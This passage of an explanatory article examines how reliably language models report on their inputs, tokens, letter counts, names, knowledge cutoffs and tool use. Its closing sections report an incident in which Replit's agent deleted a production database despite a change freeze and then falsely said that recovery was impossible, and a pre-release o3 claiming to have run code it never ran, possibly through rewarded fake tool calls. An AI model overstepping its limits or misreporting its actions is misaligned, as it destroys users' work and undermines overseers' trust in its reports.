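- GPT-4.1-mini went from 35.5 to 52.1.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a human reader just as much. Scores also stayed well below 100 with every gap marked, so part of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps matching each gap to the right line of the original.

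Letting the models reason first helped less than the marker did. It raised the average by 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. The reasoning was often several times the length of the text, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the models were reconstructing the whole document to find the gaps. That strategy uses many tokens for a 5,000-token task and is hardly practical for a 120-page report.

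Models also did worse when *fewer* lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because when many lines are deleted, several are often next to each other and a model can reproduce them together, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. This is a problem for someone checking a converted document, because a single lost footnote does harm when everything around it looks complete.

The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score much higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could answer the user's question, because AbsenceBench supplies the original for comparison. In a chat, the model has only the copy, so skill at comparing texts doesn't help.

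An omission can sometimes be detected without the original. In an ascending sequence such as 117, 125, 129, 133, the step from 117 to 125 shows that 121 is missing. This may be one reason why the best models did so well on numbers. Page numbers, numbered footnotes and cross-references can reveal gaps in a report in the same way. A model that receives notes 13 and 15 can infer that note 14 is missing, but if the text stops after note 13, the report could have only 13 notes.

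### What to ask instead

Software that shortens a file can show the gap by leaving a marker where it cut the text. A user who doesn't control the software would do better to ask questions whose answers they can check than to ask "Did you get all of it?"

The end of the file is a good place to start, because many files are cut off there. The user can ask for the exact last sentence before the endnotes, and then for the last endnote. Questions about position are also useful in services that use search, because an index matches words and meanings. It can easily find a passage about early retirement, but it can't easily find "the last sentence" unless it stores each passage's location. A correct answer about content may show only that search can find the passage, not that the model used it to write its summary.

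Gaps in other places are harder to catch. If a share *f* of the text is missing and the user asks about *k* places chosen at random, the chance that every question lands on text the model has is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For the 120,000-token file in the earlier example, *f* is about 0.53, so with search turned off, three questions would all miss the gap only 11% of the time. The 20,000-token file lost about 5%, so three questions would all miss the gap 85% of the time, and the user would need 57 questions for a 95% chance of hitting it. A wrong answer doesn't prove there is a gap, since the model may have received the passage and overlooked it.

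When a small omission matters, it is safer to split the document into parts that fit easily within the model's input limit and ask about each part separately. Developers can check for missing text without asking the model, by using an ordinary comparison program to list every line of the original file that is missing from the text their software sent.

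## Tokens and letters

The model doesn't receive individual letters, even when every page of the user's report reaches it. A tokenizer first turns the text into numbers, and one number usually stands for several letters. This is why a chatbot could explain well what a token is and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". The three questions below require different abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

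| Question | Where a correct answer could come from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is a token? | Published explanations in the training text | Read a reference on tokenizers |
| How many r's are in "strawberry"? | Spelling learned from training text, or a program the model runs | Count the letters |
| Which tokens did you receive for "strawberry"? | Text about the model's own tokenizer, or perhaps its internal states | Run the tokenizer |

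### From text to numbers

Most developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters and a large sample of text. A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, such as "t" and "h", and adds the combination to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. Common words end up as single pieces, while rare or misspelled words usually take several.

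The tokenizer then replaces each piece of the text with its number in the vocabulary. These examples for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, come from Willison's *Understanding GPT tokenizers* (2023) and OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*.

| Text | Pieces | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| "the" after a space | the | 262 |
| "The" at the start of a text | The | 464 |
| "apples" after a space | apples | 22514 |
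| "manzanas" (Spanish for apples) after a space | man, zan, as | 582, 15201, 292 |
| "antidisestablishmentarianism" | ant, idis, establishment, arian, ism | 415, 29207, 44390, 3699, 1042 |

Tokenizers split long numbers in odd places. In *Tokenizer playground*, an online demonstration, one five-digit number takes two tokens and the next takes three. OpenAI's newer tokenizers cut a run of digits into groups of up to three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas a person would group it as 1, 234 and 567.

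The model uses each number to look up a list of values learned during training. Nothing about the numbers indicates that 262 stands for a word beginning with "t", or that 464 stands for the same word with a capital letter. The model has to learn both facts from how people use the words.

### Learning to spell without letters

Some training text spells words out, for example in dictionaries, spelling lessons and explanations of acronyms. Hyphens between the letters of a word usually make each letter a separate token, so the model can learn which letters follow the word.

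The tokenizer also splits the same word differently depending on its ending, capitalization and typos. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example of one word whose variants use 19 different tokens, not counting capitals or leading spaces. A model that learns to treat these variants as the same word learns something about their shared spelling. According to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), earlier work by Kaushal and Mahowald attributes much of what models learn about letters to this variation.

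How much a model learns this way varies. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested models on spelling single tokens. LLaMA3-8B got 94.4% right, and Amber-6.7B got 58.9%. All the models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time but did worse on later letters. This is consistent with models learning spelling from text, since acronyms and alliteration provide extra information about first letters.

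Early GPT models had almost no training data for some tokens. When Riley Goodside asked GPT-4 to repeat the string "davidjl", it answered "jndl". Goodside then asked how many letters the username had, and GPT-4 replied that "jdnl" has four. Willison traces the string to a Reddit user who had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum for counting upwards. Those posts are probably why the name is in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

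Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that such *glitch tokens* are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training text. A person who had never seen the name could still copy it letter by letter, but GPT-4 received only a number it had little training on, and it answered about a different string without warning that anything was wrong. Glitch tokens still occur in newer models, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing them by splitting the affected text differently.

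### Letter counting since 2024

A model that can spell a word can't always use the spelling. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model) on common English words. The models spelled the words very well but did badly when asked whether a word contained a given letter. They could tell whether a sentence contained a given *word*, so they had understood the task. Inserting a letter after every instance of another was harder still. Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower on this than on the same task with whole words.

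A year later, Uzan and Pinter tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters, without tools. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Count a given letter | Count different letters | Position of first occurrence | Position of last occurrence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
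| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average of all seven | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The "strawberry" question, in the first column, was the easiest of the four. Models may have succeeded partly by guessing "1", because most letters in a short word occur only once. Mistral-7B did fairly well on that task and poorly on the rest, which is consistent with usually answering "1".

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Several almost always answered correctly when asked whether a word contained a letter. When asked for the total number of letters in a string, with four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% at 2 billion parameters and 95.8% at 27 billion. Wrong counts were often off by one. Gemma4-31B, for instance, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and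 reaches the model as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

The two studies disagree about how much the tokenizer contributes to errors. Without written reasoning, the models in *SyntaxBench* counted the letters of 97.7% of one-token English words correctly, but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are usually longer, though, and Uzan and Pinter found that word length predicted counting errors much better than token count did. Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter, and a letter inside a long token was harder to find.

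Comparing English words with random strings of the same length gives the tokenizer explanation some support. Random strings break into shorter tokens, so there is less spelling to remember for each token. English words and random strings differed clearly in difficulty in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps in some cases, since it can write out the letters as separate tokens and count those. But Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes less often with reasoning on (88.6% against 95.2%, with four examples). No model tested could reliably extract the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best scored 6.75%. The strongest commercial models of 2026 are much larger and probably do better.

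A model that can run programs can avoid most of these problems. Uzan and Pinter point out that each of their questions corresponds to a simple Python function, and Larni and colleagues recommend library calls for tasks that require tracking character positions. The model then only has to copy the string into the program correctly. A glitch token could still cause a wrong answer, because a model that turns "davidjl" into "jndl" would give the program the wrong string.

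### Reporting its own splits

Suppose someone asks GPT-4o how its tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism". A sensible guess follows the parts of the word: anti, dis, establish, ment, arian, ism. According to OpenAI's guide, the actual splits are:

- GPT-4: ant, idis, establish, ment, arian, ism
- GPT-4o: ant, idis, est, ablishment, arian, ism

The guess has the right number of pieces for both models. It puts four of the five breaks in the right place for GPT-4 and three of the five for GPT-4o. Someone who knew nothing about either tokenizer could do as well, so a tester who gave credit for each correct break would mistake a model's knowledge of English for knowledge of its own tokenizer.

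A model can learn right or wrong answers about its own tokens from training text. The introduction to OpenAI's guide splits "tiktoken" into t, ik and token, but the code further down, which uses GPT-4o mini's tokenizer, splits it into t, ikt and oken. Both splits are correct, but for different tokenizers. A model trained on the page could explain tokenization accurately and then illustrate it with another model's tokens.

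A model's general explanation of tokens may not apply to the model itself. OpenAI explains that "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Claude 3.5 Haiku's input can contain a separate token that makes the next word begin with a capital. If Haiku used OpenAI's explanation to describe its own input, it might well be wrong.

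Developers also change tokenizers between versions. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Willison found that the same system prompt took 7,335 tokens in that model and 5,039 in Opus 4.6. Any token splits that Opus 4.7 learned from text about earlier Claude models would be out of date.

In principle, a model could do better than repeat what it has read, because the split is part of its input. Each token occupies its own position, so the model processes "est" and "ablishment" separately. The visible text doesn't determine where the breaks are. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways to encode "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary, although one is far more probable than the rest. A model that could identify its own token boundaries would therefore have an advantage over an observer with only the text.

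Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn how its tokenizer splits words. People seldom write down where a tokenizer would split their words, and predicting the next word doesn't require marking the splits. *CUTE*, *CharBench* and *SyntaxBench* don't test whether models can report their splits. When their researchers needed to know a split, they ran the tokenizer. So the expectation that models often misstate their own splits is based on how they learn, not on a measured error rate.

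A tester could measure how reliably a model reports its own token splits by asking about words whose token breaks cut across their meaningful parts, as "ant" and "idis" split the prefix "anti". The tester could then compare the answers with those of a model that has a different tokenizer. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that capitals, spaces and nearby text can change how a word is split, so the tester can also vary these to check whether the answers reflect the actual split.

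A model with tools can run a tokenizer, provided it picks the right one. OpenAI hadn't confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 used when Willison updated a token-counting tool, so he relied on an experiment by William Liu in which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models gave identical token counts for 31 test texts. Matching counts on that many texts are good evidence that the models share a tokenizer. A match on a single word would be weak evidence, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o both use six tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" but split it differently.

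### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a task that seems to require counting characters. Many old emails and scanned documents start a new line before the text exceeds a fixed width. To predict such a line break, a model needs to track the length of the current line, the fixed width and the length of the next word, none of which is stated in the tokens.

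The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability. In one example, the width was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42, which left room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model started a new line.

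They traced the calculation through the model:

1. Early layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter.
2. Other components compare this estimate with the width of earlier lines to find how much space remains.
3. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. If the word won't fit, they raise the probability of a line break.

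The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, so the model doesn't store the count as a single quantity that grows with each character. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. The twists keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring very large values for long lines. The estimate is still approximate, and a classifier trained to read it from an early layer was typically off by about five characters.

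To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers removed the corresponding part of its activations. Its predictions became much worse where a line break came next but changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the activations representing a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, so the count helps cause that decision.

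The researchers could also mislead the model by inserting characters into the text. In records of software changes, the symbols "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers added them to the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, components that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break. Most of the 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code.

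### From an internal count to a stated one

Haiku could use its estimate of 42 characters to break a line at the right place without being able to answer "42" when asked how long the line is. Gurnee and colleagues don't report asking for the number, but they did ask the model to compare the lengths of texts. Inserting "@@" changed these answers too, as if the model had measured one of the texts from the symbols onward. The internal estimate therefore probably influences some direct answers about length, though choosing the shorter of two texts requires less precision than giving a count.

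A language model's stated letter count can differ from the count encoded in its activations. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%, and most models scored close to that. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words that the models got wrong.

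The information became harder to recover at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then pushed the model towards a habitual response. In Qwen2.5-3B this response was "1", and the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar failure when models count repeated words, in which one component overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong one. The paper examined only one prompt per condition in detail.

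Recovering a count with a classifier doesn't prove that the model was using it, since the researchers trained the classifier to find it. But these results do show that a model can fail to state information that can be recovered from inside it, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Training probably explains much of the difference. Old emails and code give a model many chances to learn where line breaks go, but hardly any to learn to state the length of the current line. Developers can add training for such reports. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), training seven small models to compare numbers written in different notations raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and to 94.8% when the training also rewarded clearer internal representations of the numbers.

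Similar training might teach a model to state the length of a line correctly. The report would then be grounded, but a character counter could give the user the same information more exactly.

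## Name, version and knowledge cutoff

A model can work out a letter count from the text it receives, but its name, its version and the age of its newest training data appear in that text only if somebody puts them there. If a user asks whether the laws cited in a report are still in force, the model's answer depends on how recent its knowledge of the law is, and the model may be wrong about that by years.

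### How a model learns its name

A model's training text mostly predates it, so the model names in that text mostly belong to earlier models. Some of the text is copied conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. A model that had learned only to continue such text would tend to call itself by a name common in it.

A model's version is harder for it to learn than its name. Recent text often mentions Claude and Gemini, but with earlier version numbers, so a new model could get its family right and its version wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists published examples of such errors. In two of them, users asked GPT-4 through the API which version it was, and it answered GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

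Developers can correct this through identity training, such as Ai2's scripted exchanges, or through the system prompt. Identity training works wherever the model runs, but changing an answer requires retraining the model. A system prompt takes minutes to edit, but a model called through the API may not have one. A model with neither can only answer from its training text.

Identity training can also work for some questions and fail for others. Google's Gemini-Pro gave its name as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Perhaps Google had trained it on too few Chinese examples. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When Li and colleagues tested it later, it answered every question about its identity with the same prepared sentences, which were accurate but probably not grounded.

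### How often models get it wrong

Li and colleagues asked 27 language models 77 questions about their identity. To get past prepared answers, they asked some questions in a language other than the main one of the model's home country. Seven models (26%) misidentified themselves. About 63% of the errors were about who created the model. Hardly any model gave the wrong name when asked directly, and the researchers infer that developers had already fixed this widely reported mistake.

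The 26% is the share of models counted as confused, not the share of answers that were wrong. One wrong answer was enough for a model to count, so even a model that erred on 1% of questions would have had a 54% chance of at least one error in 77 independent tries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

All four models that the researchers classed as fine-tuned passed, which the researchers take as a sign that further training helps. Four models are too few to show this. If fine-tuning made no difference and every model had a 26% chance of failing, all four would still pass about 30% of the time. All four were also versions of Llama 2, while the comparison group included chatbots such as GPT-4, which had plenty of further training too.

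### Why a wrong name doesn't prove copying

A model may give a competitor's name because its developer trained it on another model's answers, either on purpose or by collecting web pages, which contain a lot of chatbot output. iFlytek gave an explanation of the second kind for Spark, saying that common datasets contain links to OpenAI's pages. People often suspect that the developer copied the competitor. In a survey of 208 users by Li and colleagues, 30% chose plagiarism as the most likely cause.

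Li and colleagues compared the models' writing styles to test whether the confusion came from reuse or hallucination. They gave the models the same questions, counted the nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in each one's answers, and calculated the distance between the results. Two sizes of GPT-2 were very close. Models that had given another model's name as their own differed clearly from the model they named, and the researchers concluded that the confusion came from hallucination.

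This comparison can show that a confused model isn't simply the other model under a new name, but it can't rule out deliberate training on the other model's answers. A separate model trained that way could learn the name along with the content and still use a different mix of nouns and verbs. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. The researchers assumed from the start that developers were acting in good faith.

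The strength of a wrong name as evidence of copying depends on how often models would give that name without copying. Suppose 60% of models trained on a competitor's answers give the competitor's name, and so do 30% of models whose training data contained such answers only in web pages. Someone who thought copying was 20% likely should then raise that estimate to 33% if the model gives the competitor's name. A correct name is also weak evidence against copying, since a developer can delete every mention of "ChatGPT" from copied answers before training. Records of large-scale requests to the competitor's API would be much stronger evidence of copying.

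### Stated and effective cutoffs

The *stated cutoff* is the date that a developer publishes for the end of a model's knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the *effective cutoff*, which is defined separately for each source of text. For Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is the date of the version that the model's knowledge matches most closely. One model can therefore have several effective cutoffs. In the paper's example, someone asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

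A model may have more than one stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of model specifications, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, though both are January 2026 for that model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025. A user who checked only the second page would wrongly mark an answer of "February 2025" from Haiku 4.5 as five months off.

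### Finding the version a model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues estimate effective cutoffs without seeing the training data. Their method relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity. For example, if a 2019 page about a football club appeared many times in the training data, the model will assign the 2019 manager's name a higher probability than the successor's.

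They applied the method to Wikipedia as follows:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

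The method gave the right answer where the researchers could check it. Three models, including Pythia, were trained on a public dataset containing three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and each model predicted the March 2020 versions best. But the RedPajama models, whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, best matched versions from mid-2019.

The cause was old copies of Wikipedia articles in the training data. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave them unchanged, so a crawl from 2023 can contain versions dating back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but they often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The FalconRW dataset leaves out Wikipedia's own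 site, but a model trained on it still best matched Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, because copies on other sites remained in the data.

A second version of Pythia offers a more direct test. Its developers removed duplicates from the training data, including the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The sharp match with March 2020 disappeared, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

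The pattern is different for news articles, because newspapers mostly publish new articles instead of rewriting old ones. On *New York Times* articles, the perplexity of the older models rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. So old copies are a bigger problem for subjects where people keep revising the same text, such as tax law.

### Comparing models' answers with what they know

The perplexity method requires the probability of each token, which most chat products don't show. Outsiders can instead ask questions about specific dates and find when the answers stop being right. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built 2,226 such questions about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one, the model has to choose the inflation rate for June 2023 from 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.

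A second version of each question lists every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so the model's choice gives both an answer and a self-report. When scoring knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining 1,340 questions, guessing would score about 27%.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) also measures cutoffs with questions about dated events, and *FinCutBench* (2026) uses financial facts. The table lists their results alongside those of Qian and colleagues. The second column of Qian and colleagues' results shows when a model stops claiming to know individual facts.

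| Model | According to the model | According to the developer | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Early 2023 | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | February 2025 (reliable knowledge), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | *FinCutBench* |

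The early date for Llama may apply only to financial figures. An exact share price appears in far fewer documents than an election result, so the model might correctly answer questions about the news of 2022 but not about that year's share prices.

Developers' dates can also be too early. *FinCutBench* found that OpenAI's official dates for its Sol and Astra models were somewhat earlier than the measured dates. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. The release date is a firmer limit, because a model normally learns nothing after release except from text in its context.

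GPT-5's claims to know facts end in the same quarter as its knowledge, but they are a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact. It answered 76% of the scored questions correctly, while its claim rate on those questions works out at about 45%. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value and 61% of the time when it denied knowing it.

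Some of those denials may have been fair. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 from four options. Picking a number from a list is easier than producing it unaided, and a person could honestly deny knowing the price and still pick it correctly.

The models' self-reports in another of the researchers' tests are harder to excuse. The models were told to assume that it was the end of the month before the one in question. GPT-5 then claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of cases, down from 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so the instruction changed its self-report without changing its knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

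Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then and its real knowledge cutoff, and only 40% for quarters after that cutoff. A chatbot that agrees to answer as of an earlier date may therefore still draw on what happened later.

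### Why models guess too early a date

GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the measured date and almost three years before the official one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues mention that older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same cutoff. *LLMLagBench* suggests overcautious training or poor self-assessment as the cause. A simpler possibility is that the model repeated a date that was common in its training text by or about ChatGPT.

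A model that judged its cutoff from its own knowledge would probably place it too early, because people go on writing about each month for years. Suppose that *t* months after an event, people have written a share 1 − e<sup>−*t*/12</sup> of everything they will ever write about it. Training data that ends 3 months after the event can then include at most 22% of that text. The limit rises to 63% at 12 months and 95% at 36 months. The real rates surely vary by subject, but training data will usually contain relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff, and a model could mistake that drop for the end of its data.

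Older text can also dominate a model's answers about a change it has learned. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For changes they had learned, 12 of 16 models still gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time when the prompt contained no date. In the other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, adding a post-reform date to the system prompt reduced such answers. A tester who asks only undated questions could therefore conclude that a model's knowledge ends before the reform, even though the model would give the new answer if the question mentioned the reform.

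Models may also treat the present as close to their cutoff. Most authors write as if the present were the day of writing, and the newest training text is from just before the cutoff. Without a date in its context, a model has little basis for placing the present any later. It may not even be consistent about the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly, and the answers did not all point to the same year.

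People can still be using a model long after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, over four months after its January cutoff, and has promised not to retire it before June 2027. If people used it evenly over that year, the average conversation would take place in early December 2026, about 10 months after the cutoff. A model that had to guess the date would be more accurate if it added most of a year to its cutoff.

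### What Claude's published prompts supply

A system prompt can correct both errors by stating the cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 puts the limit of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026. It instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone today, and includes a placeholder for the current date and time. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses the same approach with a cutoff of June 2026. Both prompts instruct Claude not to confirm or deny later events that it can't look up.

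The prompts tell Claude to refer users to the support site for product questions and to the developer documentation for API questions, and they state that Claude can't consult that documentation itself. A referral is less convenient than an answer, but a model answering from memory might give an outdated price.

The prompt can also explain why a model's correct name looks wrong to the user. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, the app may pass the request to Opus 5. The user then sees Fable 5.2 in the menu but gets an answer from Opus 5. The Opus 5 prompt describes this, so the model can correctly give its name as Opus 5 and explain the mismatch.

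Such answers are only as current as the prompt. The Opus 5 prompt listed Fable 5.1 among the latest models on 30 October 2026 and Fable 5.2 by 9 November, so Opus 5 could correctly name a different latest Fable model on each date. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 describes that model as the newest in its family. If Anthropic left that sentence in place after releasing Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 would keep repeating the outdated claim.

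Anthropic also publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses only in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions. A tester could ask the same model for its name and cutoff both in the app and through the API, where none of these prompts apply. If the answers differ, the app's answers probably come from the prompt.

Even when the prompt gives the correct cutoff, the laws in the user's report may no longer be in force. Opus 5 could correctly report a May 2026 cutoff even if its knowledge of a particular law came mostly from older copies. The user can avoid this problem by turning on web search or pasting in the current text of the law.

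## Tools, undo functions and earlier reasoning

Many models can search the web, run code or change files and databases. Their users ask what the model can do, what it has just done and whether anyone can undo it. The answers depend partly on the information the harness gives the model about the product, and a wrong answer can harm the user much more than a wrong version number would.

### The Replit incident

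In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was "vibe coding" an app with Replit's coding agent, which means he described the app in ordinary language and left the programming to the agent. After about nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

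The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, didn't work for databases. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts from 18 July, in which he reports that the agent was wrong and the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

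Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the right internal documentation, which fits the second possibility. But Replit's public quick-start guide from the time, quoted by The Stack, explained that a rollback reverts the whole development environment, including database changes. Lemkin's app used one database for both development and live data, so the rollback covered the live data too.

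The agent could have checked its two claims separately, using the guide to find out whether rollbacks include databases and a list of the project's saved states to find out whether any earlier version survived. This would have required being able to open web pages or list those states. If it could do neither, it could still have told Lemkin that it didn't know and suggested trying the rollback. As The Stack points out, Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what the agent looked at first.

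The false claim probably came from training text. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which many companies use in their products. Much writing about databases describes deleting live data without a backup as permanent. A model trained on such text that has no information about Replit's rollbacks will tend to describe the loss the same way.

A false claim that something can't be done is harder to catch than a false claim that it can. If the agent had promised to restore the data and failed, Lemkin would have found out at once. But if he had believed the agent's claim that recovery was impossible, he would have had no reason to try, and the claim would have seemed true.

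The right answer has changed since then. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* in Replit's current documentation, a rollback doesn't change the database by default. The user can choose to include the development database, but not the production database, which has a separate restore function. An agent that now said a rollback doesn't restore the production database would be right, but it would still be wrong to call recovery impossible. An agent that relied on the 2025 guide would wrongly say that a rollback does restore the production database. Replit also lets only people who can edit a database restore it.

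### Explanations after the event

In screenshots that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes, the agent also explained the deletion, writing that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, but he had no way to confirm the panic. A person might also explain such an accident by saying they had panicked.

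Such an explanation is no better evidence than ChatGPT's confessions about essays it hadn't read. The blog AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT about advice it had supposedly given a month earlier to hire a giraffe as chief executive. That conversation never took place, so ChatGPT had no reasons to recall.

An undo function can also remove a real event from an agent's input. When a user returns a Replit project to an earlier state, the agent's conversation goes back to that point too. Suppose Lemkin had restored the project to the hour before the deletion and then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The conversation the agent received would have contained no deletion. The agent could have honestly denied the event, which would have been consistent with everything in its input, or it could have accepted his account and made up a reason.

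### Code that never ran

A model can also report actions it never took. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have run code when it had not. Such a claim resembles a false claim to have read a text, but it is easier to check. A model can run code only by sending a request to the harness, which can record every request. If the record is complete and contains no such request, the claim is false.

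Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests that reinforcement learning that rewarded successful tool calls may be the cause. If the scoring sometimes accepted fake calls as real, the model would have learned that an invented action can get the same reward as a real one. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for using a tool, and the scoring program checks only for a sentence that reports a tool's result. A model that answers correctly without a tool gets 1 point, or 1.2 if it adds that it ran a script. Interconnects offers this explanation as a guess. Testing it would mean searching the training records, which OpenAI holds, for fake calls that were rewarded.

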